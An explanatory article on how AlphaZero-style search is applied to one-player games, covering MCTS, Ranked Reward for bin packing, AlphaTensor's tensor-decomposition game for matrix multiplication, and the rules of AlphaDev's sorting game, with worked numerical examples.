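# Matrix multiplication, sorting and video compression as games for AlphaZero-style search

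## What does it take to turn an engineering problem into a game for one player?

In reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from numerical scores, a game for one player is any task in which a program makes a series of choices under fixed rules and receives a score for the result. Solitaire is one example, and much of engineering can be written in the same form. In 2022 and 2023, the AI laboratory DeepMind published three systems that use this approach. AlphaTensor (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022, *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*) looks for ways to multiply matrices (rectangular grids of numbers) with fewer multiplications. AlphaDev (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023, *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*) builds short sorting programs one processor instruction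 at a time. MuZero-RC (Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues, 2022, *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*) chooses how strongly a video encoder compresses each frame.

All three systems learn by planning: before each choice in a training game, they simulate many continuations and compare the results. Looking ahead toward a goal in this way is roughly what people mean when they call a system an agent. But people also wrote each game, deciding what counts as a move, what counts as a good result, and when play stops. Whether a planning system is still a tool under these conditions depends on what people specify in the game and what the planning does with it.

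### What people have to write down

The usual mathematical form for such a game is a Markov decision process. Mandhane and colleagues define it by five things:

- a set of states S, where a state is what the player (the program) gets to see at a given point;
- a set of moves A for each state;
- a transition function P(s′ | s, a), the probability that move a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function R(s, a), the number the player receives for that move;
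- a discount γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards the further off they lie (with γ = 1 they keep their full size).

"Markov" means that the next state may depend only on the current state and the move, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters. In chess, for example, the right to castle depends on whether the king has moved, so the state must record more than where the pieces are.

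A policy π(a | s) gives each move a probability in each state. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards over a whole game, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and in practice the game must have an end. Playing well means having a policy with a high expected return.

*Ranked Reward* (Laterre, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) turns packing into a one-player game in which the program fits a set of items into one bin with the smallest possible surface. A state lists the items and where the program has placed them so far. In each move, the program chooses an unplaced item, a position and an orientation. Items may not overlap, and each needs physical support under its centre of gravity. The reward is zero until every item is in the bin, and then it is C\*/C, where C is the bin's surface and C\* is the surface of an ideal bin with no wasted space. The two-dimensional version uses width plus height instead of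 surface. For example, items with a total area of 100 would ideally fill a 10 by 10 square, so C\* is 20. If the program needs a 12 by 10 bin, C is 22 and the reward is 20/22, about 0.91.

This specification of the states, the moves, their effects, the score and the limits is called the formulation, and people write it before any search begins. This one may be too simple for loading a real van, because it leaves out which boxes are fragile and which has to come out first.

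People also have to supply a way to run the game many times with little computation. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program from which all three systems descend, played 44 million games of chess against itself in training. It started with little more than the rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists what the team put in: a network whose shape matches the grid of the board, perfect knowledge of the rules for simulating and scoring games, an encoding of positions and moves, the typical number of legal moves (to scale the random noise that keeps play varied), and a maximum length after which a chess or shogi game counts as a draw. The chess encoding has 119 board-shaped layers of input and room for 4,672 different moves. Not every such choice matters much. When the team replaced the board-shaped layout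 of moves with a flat list, training slowed slightly and the final result was almost the same.

The people who set up the game must also define its score. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, treat the computation of rewards as external to the learner, because it defines the task and the learner must not be able to change it at will. They also point out that a task can remain just as hard when the learner knows all its rules, as when a person knows exactly how a Rubik's cube works but still can't solve it.

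### Playing without an opponent

AlphaZero learned by self-play, with the same program on both sides of the board. Success is winning, as defined by the rules of chess. Self-play also keeps the difficulty about right, because the opponent is a copy of the program, equally strong and improving at the same pace. Against a much weaker opponent, every move wins and the program has nothing to learn from, as Laterre and colleagues explain, while against a much stronger one every move loses.

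A box-packing program has no such rival. A score of 0.91 might be excellent for one set of boxes and poor for another, and nothing pushes the program to improve once it does tolerably well. Laterre and colleagues made the program compete with its own recent results. They kept its last 250 scores and set a threshold at, for example, the 75th percentile. A packing above the threshold counted as +1 and one below it as −1. An imperfect packing exactly at the threshold got +1 or −1 at random, because a guaranteed win would have rewarded the program for not improving.

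With ten items, the algorithm did better with this ranking than with raw scores at all three percentiles tested (50, 75 and 90), and 75 worked best. With 20, 30 or 50 items, the 50th percentile worked best. People must therefore also choose the percentile, and the best choice varies with the problem.

The substitute is less reliable than a real opponent because each packing game starts from different boxes, and a low rank may only mean that the boxes were awkward. In chess, both players share one game, so the winner's moves were better than the loser's in a fairly direct sense. Laterre and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking is noisy and say their method suits problems whose instances are about equally hard.

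DeepMind's three teams each found a different way to score a game without an opponent. Fawzi and colleagues subtract a point for each move AlphaTensor makes, so shorter games score higher and no win is needed. Mankowitz and colleagues define a win for AlphaDev as a correct program that also runs fast. Mandhane and colleagues compare each new encoding with a running average of MuZero-RC's past results for the same video and target size, because some videos and target sizes are harder than others.

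### How the search picks a move

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) builds a tree of possible futures. The root is the current state, each branch is a move, and each further node is the state that the move leads to. Two learned functions guide the growth of the tree. A policy network takes a state and gives each move a probability, which serves as the search's prior opinion of that move. A value network takes a state and estimates the return still to come. (In AlphaZero these are two outputs of a single neural network, but it is easier to think of them as two.)

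The search consists of many simulations, and each goes like this:

1. Select. Start at the root and follow moves down the tree, at every node taking the move with the highest selection score, until the path leaves the part of the tree that already exists.
2. Expand. Add a node for the new state.
3. Evaluate. Run the networks once on that state, to get priors for its moves and an estimate of its value.
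4. Back up. Carry the estimate back along the path to the root, adding any rewards collected on the way, and update the average value and the visit count of every move on the path.

In a game where each move subtracts one point, a simulation that makes three moves from the root and reaches a state with an estimated value of −4 returns a value of −7 to the root.

Everything hangs on the selection score. For a move a it is

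score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

where Q(a) is the average result of past simulations through that move, P(a) its prior, n(a) the number of visits it has had, N the total number of visits to all moves from that state, and c a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well. The other favours moves that the policy network rates highly and the search has hardly looked at, and it fades as visits to the move pile up.

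Suppose values run from 0 to 1. The constant c is 1.25, as in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019). Move A has an average of 0.6, a prior of 0.1 and 20 visits. Move B has an average of 0.5, a prior of 0.6 and 4 visits. Many other moves share the remaining prior, each with too little to matter, and the search has visited none of them. N is then 24, and its square root is about 4.90.

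- A: 0.6 + 1.25 × 0.1 × 4.90 / 21 ≈ 0.629
- B: 0.5 + 1.25 × 0.6 × 4.90 / 5 ≈ 1.235

The search follows B next, although A has the better record. (The published formula adds a small logarithmic term to c, which here changes B's score only in the third decimal.) If that simulation returns 0, B's average drops from 0.5 to 0.4 and its score to about 1.03, still well above A's. If simulations through B kept returning exactly 0.5, B's strong prior would keep the search on B for 35 simulations in a row before it returned to A.

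When the simulations run out, the program plays the most-visited move or, in training, picks one at random, with more-visited moves more likely. AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor that played only Go, ran 1,600 simulations per move, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). AlphaZero ran 800 in training, which is very few by the standards of game programs. In chess, AlphaZero searched about 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for the conventional program Stockfish, and won their 100-game match without losing a game.

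This search method needs some changes for one-player games, and *Alphazzle* (2023), a paper on a program for jigsaw puzzles, gives two reasons. First, the selection rule is designed for results within a narrow fixed range, but the score of a one-player game can be any number. Second, the values that the search finds are only lower bounds on what the player could achieve. A chess opponent can avoid your best line, but a player alone in a game without chance can always play a good line once they have found it, so an average over good and bad attempts underestimates the position.

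In 2008, Schadd, Winands and colleagues changed both the selection and back-up steps for a one-player version of the search, which they tried on the puzzle SameGame. Schrittwieser and colleagues rescale values to between 0 and 1, using the range found in the tree so far. If that range is −60 to −48, a move worth −51 counts as 0.75. Fawzi and colleagues deliberately make their search optimistic by using a risk-seeking value instead of the mean of the predicted returns, because the game involves no chance and only the best game they find is useful.

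### How search and networks train each other

At the start of training, the networks are random and their predictions are useless. The search still improves on these predictions because it looks ahead and reaches some actual outcomes. The networks then train on the search's results in the next round.

Say the policy network gave B a prior of 0.6 and A a prior of 0.1, and after 800 simulations B has 600 visits and A has 120. Divided by 800, the visit counts give 0.75 for B and 0.15 for A. Training then adjusts the policy network so that its output for this state moves toward those figures. The value network has a different target, namely what happened in the end. Silver and colleagues combine both aims in a single quantity to minimise:

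loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + a small penalty on large weights

Here z is the outcome of the game, v is the network's prediction of that outcome, π is the list of shares from the search, and p is the network's list of probabilities. The squared term penalizes the difference between v and z, and the middle term penalizes p for differing from π.

A better policy network reduces the number of simulations the next search wastes on hopeless moves, and a better value network makes each simulation more informative. The stronger search produces visit counts that are better training targets, and the cycle repeats. In chess and shogi, the game's outcome z is −1, 0 or +1. For a single player, *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) replaces z with the game's return and leaves the rest of the algorithm unchanged. The paper uses this method to train planners for Tetris, Pac-Man and Snake.

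The relative contributions of search and the networks to the final skill vary by game. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that longer searches kept improving play in Go. Across 57 Atari video games, the benefit was slight and levelled off at around 100 simulations, and the program did well even when it followed the policy network with no real search. They think the network had already learned most of what it could from search by the end of training.

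Each network learns only the game it was trained on. AlphaZero's shogi network cannot play Go well, as *Learning to Play* (2026) notes, even though the same algorithm trained the networks for both games. The same algorithm can be used for a new engineering problem, but someone has to write a new game and start training again.

### True rules and learned rules

For each move AlphaZero simulates, code that implements the exact rules computes the next position, lists the legal replies and checks whether the game has ended. In MuZero, the successor introduced by Schrittwieser and colleagues, a learned dynamics model replaces this code inside the search. One network turns the program's observations into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The dynamics model takes a hidden state and a move and predicts the next hidden state and the reward. Another network predicts the policy and value from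 the hidden state. The networks are trained only to predict rewards, values and policies over the next few moves (five in the original experiments), so the hidden state need not contain enough information to reconstruct the board.

That turned out to be enough. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go.

MuZero plays "without knowing the rules" in the sense that it has no copy of them to use when it searches. The real game still runs during training. It receives the moves MuZero actually plays, returns observations and rewards, and supplies the list of legal moves at the root of each search. People still have to write the game, or connect the program to a real process that can serve as one.

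Video encoding shows why a learned model is useful. An encoder is intricate software, and how strongly it compresses one frame affects the frames that refer back to it. Mandhane and colleagues describe it as a black box with no explicit equation to plan with. Planning with the encoder itself is possible in principle, but it would mean rewinding the encoder and encoding ahead for every simulation. MuZero-RC runs 200 simulations per frame in training, so a 150-frame clip would require at least 30,000 extra encoding steps. With a learned model, the real encoder goes through the clip once, and each of the 30,000 simulations uses a pass through a neural network instead.

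A learned model introduces error, and a plan is only as good as the model behind it. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that an inaccurate model caused the early plateau on Atari. There is little reason to accept such error when the true rules are exact and quick to compute. A move in AlphaTensor's game is a subtraction, which needs no learned approximation. Fawzi and colleagues therefore built on AlphaZero, as did Mankowitz and colleagues, whose game can execute each new instruction to get the result.

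### Tool, agent and sealed

In this field, "agent" is a technical term that implies little about the system it describes. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* uses it for the learner and decision maker, as opposed to the environment the learner interacts with. A program that plays noughts and crosses is an agent in this sense, and all three DeepMind papers routinely use the word for their systems.

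In everyday usage, roughly, a tool computes an answer for people to use, while an agent pursues a goal by acting. Both descriptions can seem to fit the same program, and people who try to draw a sharper line use competing criteria.

A system is sealed if its moves affect only the state of its game, so that its results reach the world only through people or through a fixed interface. The box-packing program is sealed when it prints a list of positions for a warehouse worker to follow or ignore. If the same program steers a robot arm as it plays, each move shifts a real box and the system is no longer sealed, even if the algorithm is unchanged. MuZero-RC has affected the world through a fixed interface. DeepMind's *MuZero's first step from research into the real world* (2022) reports its use on a portion of YouTube's live traffic, where it passes the encoder one whole number from 0 to 255 for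 each frame.

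## How does AlphaTensor turn matrix multiplication into a game?

In AlphaTensor's game, the player subtracts simple patterns from a block of numbers until only zeros remain. Every finished game gives a method for multiplying matrices, and shorter games give methods that use fewer multiplications.

Take two 2 × 2 matrices, A and B. By the schoolbook method, each entry of their product C comes from one row of A and one column of B:

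- c11 = a11·b11 + a12·b21
- c12 = a11·b12 + a12·b22
- c21 = a21·b11 + a22·b21
- c22 = a21·b12 + a22·b22

This takes eight multiplications and four additions. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that needs only seven multiplications. According to *Discovering novel algorithms with AlphaTensor* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022), this shocked mathematicians, who had believed for centuries that nobody could beat the schoolbook method.

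### What one multiplication is worth

Strassen's method is inefficient for single numbers, since it needs 18 additions and subtractions where the schoolbook method needs four. It becomes useful when applied to blocks. If two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices are each divided into four 512 × 512 blocks, the same formulas hold with blocks in place of numbers. Adding two blocks takes about 262,000 additions, while multiplying them by the schoolbook method takes about 134 million multiplications, so avoiding one block multiplication saves far more work than the extra block additions create.

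Each of the seven block products can use the same trick on smaller blocks. Ten rounds of halving reduce a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix to single numbers, for a total of 7¹⁰, or about 282 million, multiplications. The schoolbook method needs 8¹⁰, or about 1.07 billion.

If a scheme multiplies n × n matrices with R multiplications, applying it recursively to N × N matrices takes on the order of N to the power log_n R operations, where log_n R is the power to which n must be raised to give R. This exponent is 3 for the schoolbook method and log₂ 7, about 2.81, for Strassen's. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a preprint in November 2026 that puts the lowest possible exponent at 9/4, and that OpenAI says it has formalized the result in the proof checker Lean. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026)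 gives an explicit algorithm for that exponent, but the algorithm is "galactic", with hidden constants too large for any practical use. AlphaTensor instead looks for small, explicit schemes that real programs could run.

The formulas work on blocks only if they never swap a factor from A with a factor from B, because XY and YX usually differ when X and Y are matrices. A method by Winograd multiplies 4 × 4 matrices of ordinary numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than two rounds of Strassen's, but it relies on such swaps. It therefore cannot work recursively on larger matrices, so Fawzi and colleagues leave it out of their comparisons.

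### The matrix multiplication tensor

A tensor here is a three-dimensional block of numbers. For 2 × 2 matrices, the block is 4 × 4 × 4, with one dimension for the four entries of A, one for those of B, and one for those of C. Each cell therefore corresponds to one entry from each matrix. It holds a 1 if the product of the entries from A and B is part of the sum for the entry of C, and a 0 otherwise. For example, the cell (a12, b21, c11) holds a 1 because the sum for c11 includes a12·b21.

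Eight of the tensor's 64 cells hold a 1, one for each multiplication in the schoolbook method. The tensor doesn't depend on the numbers in A and B, so it is the same for every pair of 2 × 2 matrices. For n × n matrices, the tensor has n² cells along each side and contains n³ ones.

The simplest tensors, called rank-one tensors, are built from three lists of numbers. Let u have one number for each entry of A, v one for each entry of B, and w one for each entry of C. The rank-one tensor u ⊗ v ⊗ w has the number uᵢ·vⱼ·wₖ in cell (i, j, k). Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication* explains that each rank-one tensor corresponds to a single step of an algorithm. In that step, the computer adds up the entries of A weighted by u, adds up the entries of B weighted by v, multiplies the two sums, and adds the product, weighted by w, to the entries of C.

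Now suppose that R rank-one tensors add up to the matrix multiplication tensor T. By the definition of T, each entry of the product is

cₖ = Σ Tᵢⱼₖ aᵢ bⱼ, summed over all i and j.

Replacing T by the sum of R terms and regrouping gives

cₖ = Σᵣ wₖ⁽ʳ⁾ · (Σᵢ uᵢ⁽ʳ⁾ aᵢ) · (Σⱼ vⱼ⁽ʳ⁾ bⱼ).

Each r requires one multiplication of a sum from A by a sum from B, so the whole product takes R multiplications. Multiplying by the fixed numbers in u, v and w does not count, because they are small constants (2a is just a + a). *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F₂* (Medley, Gokul and colleagues, 2026) gives this derivation and its converse, that any way of multiplying the matrices with R such multiplications yields R rank-one terms that add up to T. The smallest possible R is the rank of the tensor. Finding the scheme with the fewest multiplications is therefore the same problem as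 finding the shortest sum of rank-one terms that equals T.

Computing the rank of a three-dimensional tensor is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases, whereas efficient methods for ordinary two-dimensional matrices are over two centuries old. In 2022, the best known scheme for multiplying 3 × 3 matrices dated from 1976 and used 23 multiplications, and nobody knew whether it was optimal.

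### The rules of TensorGame

Fawzi and colleagues call their game TensorGame. Its formulation has five parts:

- State: the tensor S that remains to be cleared. At the start S is T. The network also receives the last seven moves and the number of moves so far.
- Move: three lists u, v and w. In ordinary arithmetic, their entries must come from {−2, −1, 0, 1, 2}.
- Effect: the game subtracts u ⊗ v ⊗ w from S.
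- Score: −1 for every move.
- End: the game stops when S contains only zeros, or after 125 moves, in which case the player also pays a penalty.

The move limit keeps a weak player from continuing a game forever. It equals the number of moves the schoolbook method takes for 5 × 5 matrices, the largest size in the experiments.

The penalty depends on how much of the tensor is left. To compute it, the game cuts the remaining tensor S into flat slices and adds up their matrix ranks. A slice of rank r is a sum of r simple pieces, so r rank-one tensors are enough to clear it, and the total is therefore an upper bound on the rank of S. The starting tensor for 2 × 2 matrices has four slices of rank 2, which gives 8, the number of multiplications in the schoolbook method. The penalty removes the incentive to run out of moves on purpose. It also grades failures, because a player who has nearly cleared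 the tensor loses fewer points than one who is far from clearing it. This is useful early in training, when most games end in failure.

When S reaches zero, the tensor T minus all the moves equals zero, so the moves add up to T. By the derivation above, they form a correct algorithm for every pair of matrices of that size, so there is no need to test it on examples. The entries are whole numbers, so there is no rounding error, whereas methods that adjust continuous numbers tend to end with sums that only approximately equal T. A badly trained network can make a game long or leave it unfinished, but every finished game gives a correct algorithm. A finished game does not prove that no shorter one exists.

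### Strassen's method, move by move

On each move, a player using the schoolbook method picks one cell containing a 1 and sets it to zero by choosing u, v and w with a single 1 each and zeros elsewhere. The tensor starts with eight non-zero cells, so the game ends after eight moves with a score of −8.

Strassen's first product is (a11 + a22)(b11 + b22), which goes into c11 and c22. With the entries of each matrix in the order 11, 12, 21, 22, the coefficient lists for A, B and C are all (1, 0, 0, 1). The resulting rank-one tensor has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 non-zero cells. Subtracting it from T turns two ones into zeros, at (a11, b11, c11) and (a22, b22, c22), and turns six zeros into −1. The board now has 12 non-zero cells instead of eight.

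| Move | Product | Goes into | Non-zero cells left | Schoolbook game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | (a11 + a22)(b11 + b22) | c11, c22 | 12 | 7 |
| 2 | (a21 + a22) b11 | c21, −c22 | 12 | 6 |
| 3 | a11 (b12 − b22) | c12, c22 | 12 | 5 |
| 4 | a22 (b21 − b11) | c11, c21 | 10 | 4 |
| 5 | (a11 + a12) b22 | −c11, c12 | 8 | 3 |
| 6 | (a21 − a11)(b11 + b12) | c22 | 4 | 2 |
| 7 | (a12 − a22)(b21 + b22) | c11 | 0 | 1 |

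After five moves, Strassen's board has eight non-zero cells, as many as at the start, while the schoolbook board has only three. Strassen's game still finishes first, in two more moves rather than three, because its eight cells form two patterns of four and a single move clears each pattern.

A greedy player, who always takes the move that leaves the fewest non-zero cells, would not start with any of Strassen's seven products, because each one raises the count when played first. The sum of slice ranks is a better guide at move five, where it is exactly 2, but it also rises after the first move in the table, from 8 to 10. To play well, AlphaTensor needs its value network to learn which boards with many non-zero cells are close to the end.

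There are far too many sequences of moves to try them all. A 2 × 2 move has 12 entries with five allowed values each, so there are 5¹², or about 244 million, raw moves, and about 5 × 10⁵⁸ sequences of seven moves. Some raw moves do nothing, and others are duplicates, since flipping the signs of both u and v changes nothing. A 4 × 4 move has 48 entries, so there are more than 10³³ raw moves, compared with 4,672 in AlphaZero's chess.

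### What the team added to AlphaZero

AlphaZero's policy network gives every possible move a probability, which is impossible when there are 10³³ moves. AlphaTensor's network instead generates a move in pieces, each depending on the ones before, much as a language model generates text. In each new state it draws 32 samples, and the search considers only those. If none of them is good, running more simulations won't find a good move from that state. Subtraction gives the same result in any order, so the search also merges positions reached by playing the same moves in different orders. Strassen's seven moves, for example, can be played in 5,040 orders.

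An untrained player almost never clears a large tensor, so it can learn little from its own games. The team therefore made synthetic games by working backwards from solutions, since adding up rank-one terms is far easier than splitting a tensor into them. A short program drew random lists u, v and w, mostly zeros, added up the resulting tensors, and recorded the sum as a starting position and the terms as a solution. The team made 5 million of these games and trained the network to imitate the solutions. The synthetic games made up 90% of the training data for the first 10,000 steps and 25% after that, with most of the rest coming from AlphaTensor's own games. Random tensors look rather different from matrix multiplication tensors, but the mixture worked much better than either source alone.

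The team also added random changes of basis. A matrix A can be described by independent combinations of its entries, such as a11 + a12 in place of a11, as long as there are as many combinations as entries. Doing this to A, B and C gives a tensor with different numbers but the same rank, and any solution can be translated back into the original entries. The team prepared 100,000 changes of basis, and nearly every game began from a tensor transformed by one of them. This makes the games more varied, and the player needs to succeed in only one basis. The team used only changes of basis that keep whole numbers whole after translation.

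Reordering the slices of a tensor does not change its rank, so the network's layers are designed to ignore the order of rows and columns. Each time the search runs the network, the program also shuffles the tensor and flips some of its signs at random, then reverses these changes in the suggested moves.

AlphaTensor's value network predicts a range of possible returns, and its search uses a risk-seeking value, the average of the predictions above the 75th percentile. Suppose one state leads to a return of −50 or −60 with equal probability, and another always leads to −54. The second state has the better average return, −54 against −55, but the search ranks the first higher because its risk-seeking value is −50.

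Fawzi and colleagues repeated the 4 × 4 experiment in ordinary arithmetic with one component switched off each time:

| Component removed | Multiplications in the scheme found |
|---|---|
| Synthetic games | 64 |
| AlphaTensor's own games | 60 |
| Changes of basis | 58 |
| Random shuffles and sign flips | 53 |
| Retraining on the best games | 52 |
| Prediction of return quantiles | 52 |
| None | 49 |

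Without the synthetic games, AlphaTensor did no better than the schoolbook method, which takes 4³ = 64 multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices. It learned from scratch in the sense that it started without knowing any matrix multiplication algorithm, but the table leaves little doubt that the additions people made to the search were essential.

Finally, the team trained one player for many sizes. Each game uses a randomly chosen size, multiplying an n × m matrix by an m × p matrix where n, m and p are at most 5, and pads the tensor with zeros to the largest size, 25 × 25 × 25. In arithmetic modulo 2, the player trained on all sizes found a 4 × 4 scheme with 47 multiplications, while a player trained only on 4 × 4 reached 49. To investigate why, the team trained a new player. It quickly found 47 again when its training examples included solutions for both 3 × 3 by 3 × 4 and 3 × 4 by 4 × 4, but not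 when they included solutions for only one of those sizes.

Training ran on TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. The network trained on 64 cores for 600,000 steps, with each step using 2,048 positions, while 1,600 copies of the program played games to generate training data. Each search used 200 simulations per move at first and 800 later. The whole process took about a week.

### What AlphaTensor found in 2022

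The 47-multiplication scheme for 4 × 4 matrices drew the most attention of AlphaTensor's results. Applying Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, and nobody had improved on that in over 50 years. AlphaTensor's scheme lowers the exponent from 2.81 to 2.778. For 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, six rounds of recursion with it take about 22% fewer multiplications than with the 49-multiplication scheme.

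It works only modulo 2, however, where every number is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. Adding and subtracting are then the same, which leaves more ways for unwanted terms to cancel. The team tried to convert its 47-step schemes, and its 96-step schemes for 5 × 5 matrices, to ordinary numbers by giving each 1 a plus or minus sign. A SAT solver, a program that settles logical yes-or-no problems, proved that no choice of signs works for any of them. Other schemes of those lengths might still exist in ordinary arithmetic, but AlphaTensor did not find any. For 4 × 4 matrices modulo 2, 47 steps is still the record, though the search Medley and colleagues describe reaches it in about 40 seconds on one graphics processor.

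In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor's clearest gain was in multiplying a 4 × 5 matrix by a 5 × 5 matrix. The schoolbook method takes 100 multiplications, and the best previously known scheme took 80. AlphaTensor found a scheme that takes 76 and works for any numbers.

People also combined AlphaTensor's schemes into larger ones and improved the best known counts for more than 70 products with dimensions up to 12. For a 5 × 8 matrix times an 8 × 10 matrix, they used a known scheme with 33 multiplications for some blocks and an AlphaTensor scheme with 47 for others. The total was 287, against 291 before. (The 47 here belongs to a different size, 3 × 4 by 4 × 5.)

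For 4 × 4 matrices in ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor only matched Strassen's 49 multiplications. Until then, the only known schemes with 49 multiplications were Strassen's method applied twice. The team found at least 14,235 other schemes, no two of them equivalent. Two schemes are equivalent if a symmetry of the problem turns one into the other, for instance by swapping the roles of the matrices. To show that two schemes were not equivalent, the team computed quantities that these symmetries leave unchanged and checked that they differed.

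The variety has some practical value. One of the new schemes has slightly tighter bounds on rounding error than Strassen's method applied twice, although rounding error did not affect the score. A program that stopped at the first 49-step game would probably have missed this scheme.

The same game works for any operation that is linear in each of two inputs, because every such operation can be written as a tensor. One example is multiplying a vector by a skew-symmetric matrix, in which each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal. AlphaTensor found many solutions for small sizes. Researchers noticed a regular pattern in some of them, extended it to every size n and proved that it always works. The resulting method takes (n − 1)(n + 2)/2 multiplications. For n = 100 that is 5,049, about half as many as earlier methods needed.

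Sometimes the team had to change the rules. For a problem in arithmetic modulo 17, a full move had about 10²⁹ possibilities, so the team let the player choose u, v and w in three separate moves. This made games three times as long but reduced each move to roughly 7 billion options. The solutions are the same under both sets of rules, but how hard they are to find differs. With this and a few other changes, AlphaTensor rediscovered the Fourier transform, which is the optimal method for that problem.

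### Adding running time to the score

Using fewer multiplications does not always make a program faster, because additions and moving data also take time, and compilers can merge only some operations. In a further experiment, Fawzi and colleagues added measured speed to the score but kept the same moves. They used an Nvidia V100 graphics processor (GPU) and a TPU v2 to multiply 8,192 × 8,192 matrices, cutting each matrix into 16 blocks. They applied the scheme once, without recursion, and multiplied the blocks with the chip's usual routine.

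When a game produced a correct scheme, the program turned it into code, compiled it and ran it on the chip. The player then received a bonus:

bonus = 5 × (time of Strassen's method applied twice ÷ time of the new scheme − 0.8)

A scheme that equals Strassen's speed earns a bonus of 5 × 0.2 = 1 point. If Strassen's method takes 5% longer than the new scheme, the ratio is 1.05 and the bonus is 1.25 points. That speed gain adds a quarter of a point, while each extra multiplication subtracts a full point. A scheme would have to raise the ratio by 0.2 to make up for a 50th multiplication, so speed mostly decides between schemes of the same length. The team switched the bonus on only late in training, once AlphaTensor was already finding short schemes.

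Run times were hard to measure reliably because GPUs change their clock speed while they run. With a standard timing method, the estimated advantage of the same scheme varied from 4% to 11.6%. A search that keeps the highest-scoring schemes would tend to keep those with lucky measurements. The team therefore timed Strassen's method right next to each new scheme, used the ratio of the two times, and repeated the measurement. They measured schemes in the top 5% on 17 machines and used the median. Timing every continuation considered during the search would have been far too slow, so an additional part of the network predicted the bonus.

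The schemes that came out use as many multiplications as Strassen's method applied twice, and more additions. They run faster anyway, because the compiler can merge their operations more effectively. On the TPU at size 8,192, AlphaTensor's scheme was 10.3% faster than the standard routine, and Strassen's method was 6.6% faster. On the V100, the median gain was 8.5% according to *Optimizing Matrix Multiplication*, a summary of the research, while the team measured about 4.2% for Strassen's method. (DeepMind's announcement spoke of 10–20%, which is too generous for the V100 at this size.)

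The gains depend partly on the chip and matrix size a scheme was tuned for. A scheme tuned for one chip did less well on the other. On 16,384 × 16,384 matrices, the TPU scheme tuned for size 8,192 gained 11.2%, while one tuned for 16,384 gained 13.5%. AlphaTensor had no description of either chip and learned about them only through the bonus.

### The allowed entries

The limitation Fawzi and colleagues name is the preset list of entries. Someone has to choose which values may appear in u, v and w before the search begins, so the search will miss any efficient scheme that needs other values. They suggest that a future system might search for the list as well.

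The changes of basis loosen this restriction a little. A solution that uses only −2 to 2 in a new basis can have other entries when converted back to the original one, and some of the 49-step schemes contain −3 and −4. But the conversion always turns integers into integers, so the search can't find a scheme that depends on a fraction such as ½, however long it runs.

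## How does AlphaDev turn sorting into a game?

In AlphaDev's game, the player writes a sorting program one processor instruction at a time. One wrong instruction can break a program that sorted correctly a move earlier, so the game has to test each program as well as score it. AlphaTensor's game doesn't need these tests, because reducing the board to all zeros guarantees a correct algorithm.

### Why small sorts matter

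Most fast sorting methods divide a long list into shorter ones until the pieces are short enough for a simple routine to sort. Merge sort, for example, halves the list each time and then merges the sorted pieces. Eight rounds of halving turn 1,024 numbers into 256 lists of four, so one call to sort 1,024 numbers can lead to 256 calls to a routine that sorts four.

LLVM, an open-source compiler project, added AlphaDev's routines to libc++, its standard C++ library. The libc++ sort function has separate routines for exactly three, four and five elements (sort 3, sort 4 and sort 5). Mankowitz and colleagues estimate that computers run these routines trillions of times a day. The team also worked on variable sorts, such as VarSort4, which sorts any list of up to four elements.

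### Registers, conditional moves and sorting networks

A processor works in registers, a small set of slots that each hold one number. AlphaDev's sorting programs need only a few kinds of instruction. A move copies a number between memory and a register or from one register to another. A compare records in a flag whether one number is less than, equal to or greater than another. A conditional move copies a number only if the flag has a certain value, such as "less".

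Programs can also branch, which means using the flag to decide whether to jump to a different set of instructions. Modern processors guess which way a branch will go, and a wrong guess wastes time. When the numbers being sorted are in random order, branches are hard to predict. Code that uses conditional moves instead of branches runs the same instructions whatever the input, so the processor doesn't have to guess.

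The basic step of a branch-free sort is the compare-and-swap, which puts two numbers in order. Ullrich and Hack (2024), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, give the usual code for it. With the numbers in registers P and Q and a spare register T, it takes four instructions:

1. Copy P to T.
2. Compare Q with P.
3. If Q was less, copy Q to P.
4. If Q was less, copy T to Q.

If P holds 9 and Q holds 4, T becomes 9, P becomes 4 and Q becomes 9. The first instruction is necessary because the third overwrites P.

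A sorting network is a fixed list of compare-and-swaps that puts any input in order. To sort three numbers A, B and C, a network can compare-and-swap B with C, then A with C, then A with B. These steps turn the list 9, 8, 7 into 9, 7, 8, then 8, 7, 9, then 7, 8, 9.

These networks were the human benchmarks for AlphaDev's fixed sorts. The network for three numbers has three compare-and-swaps, which take 12 instructions, and three moves from memory and three back bring the total to 18. The best networks for four and five numbers have five and nine compare-and-swaps, for totals of 28 and 46 instructions including the moves.

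### The rules of AssemblyGame

Mankowitz and colleagues call their game AssemblyGame, after assembly language, the readable form of processor instructions. Its formulation is as follows:

- State: the program so far, together with the contents of memory and registers after that program has run on a set of test inputs.
- Move: one legal instruction, which the game adds to the end of the program.
- Effect: the game runs the longer program on the test inputs and updates memory and registers.
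- Score: points for correct outputs, combined with either a penalty for each instruction or a measure of the program's running time (its latency).
- End: the game stops after a limited number of moves.

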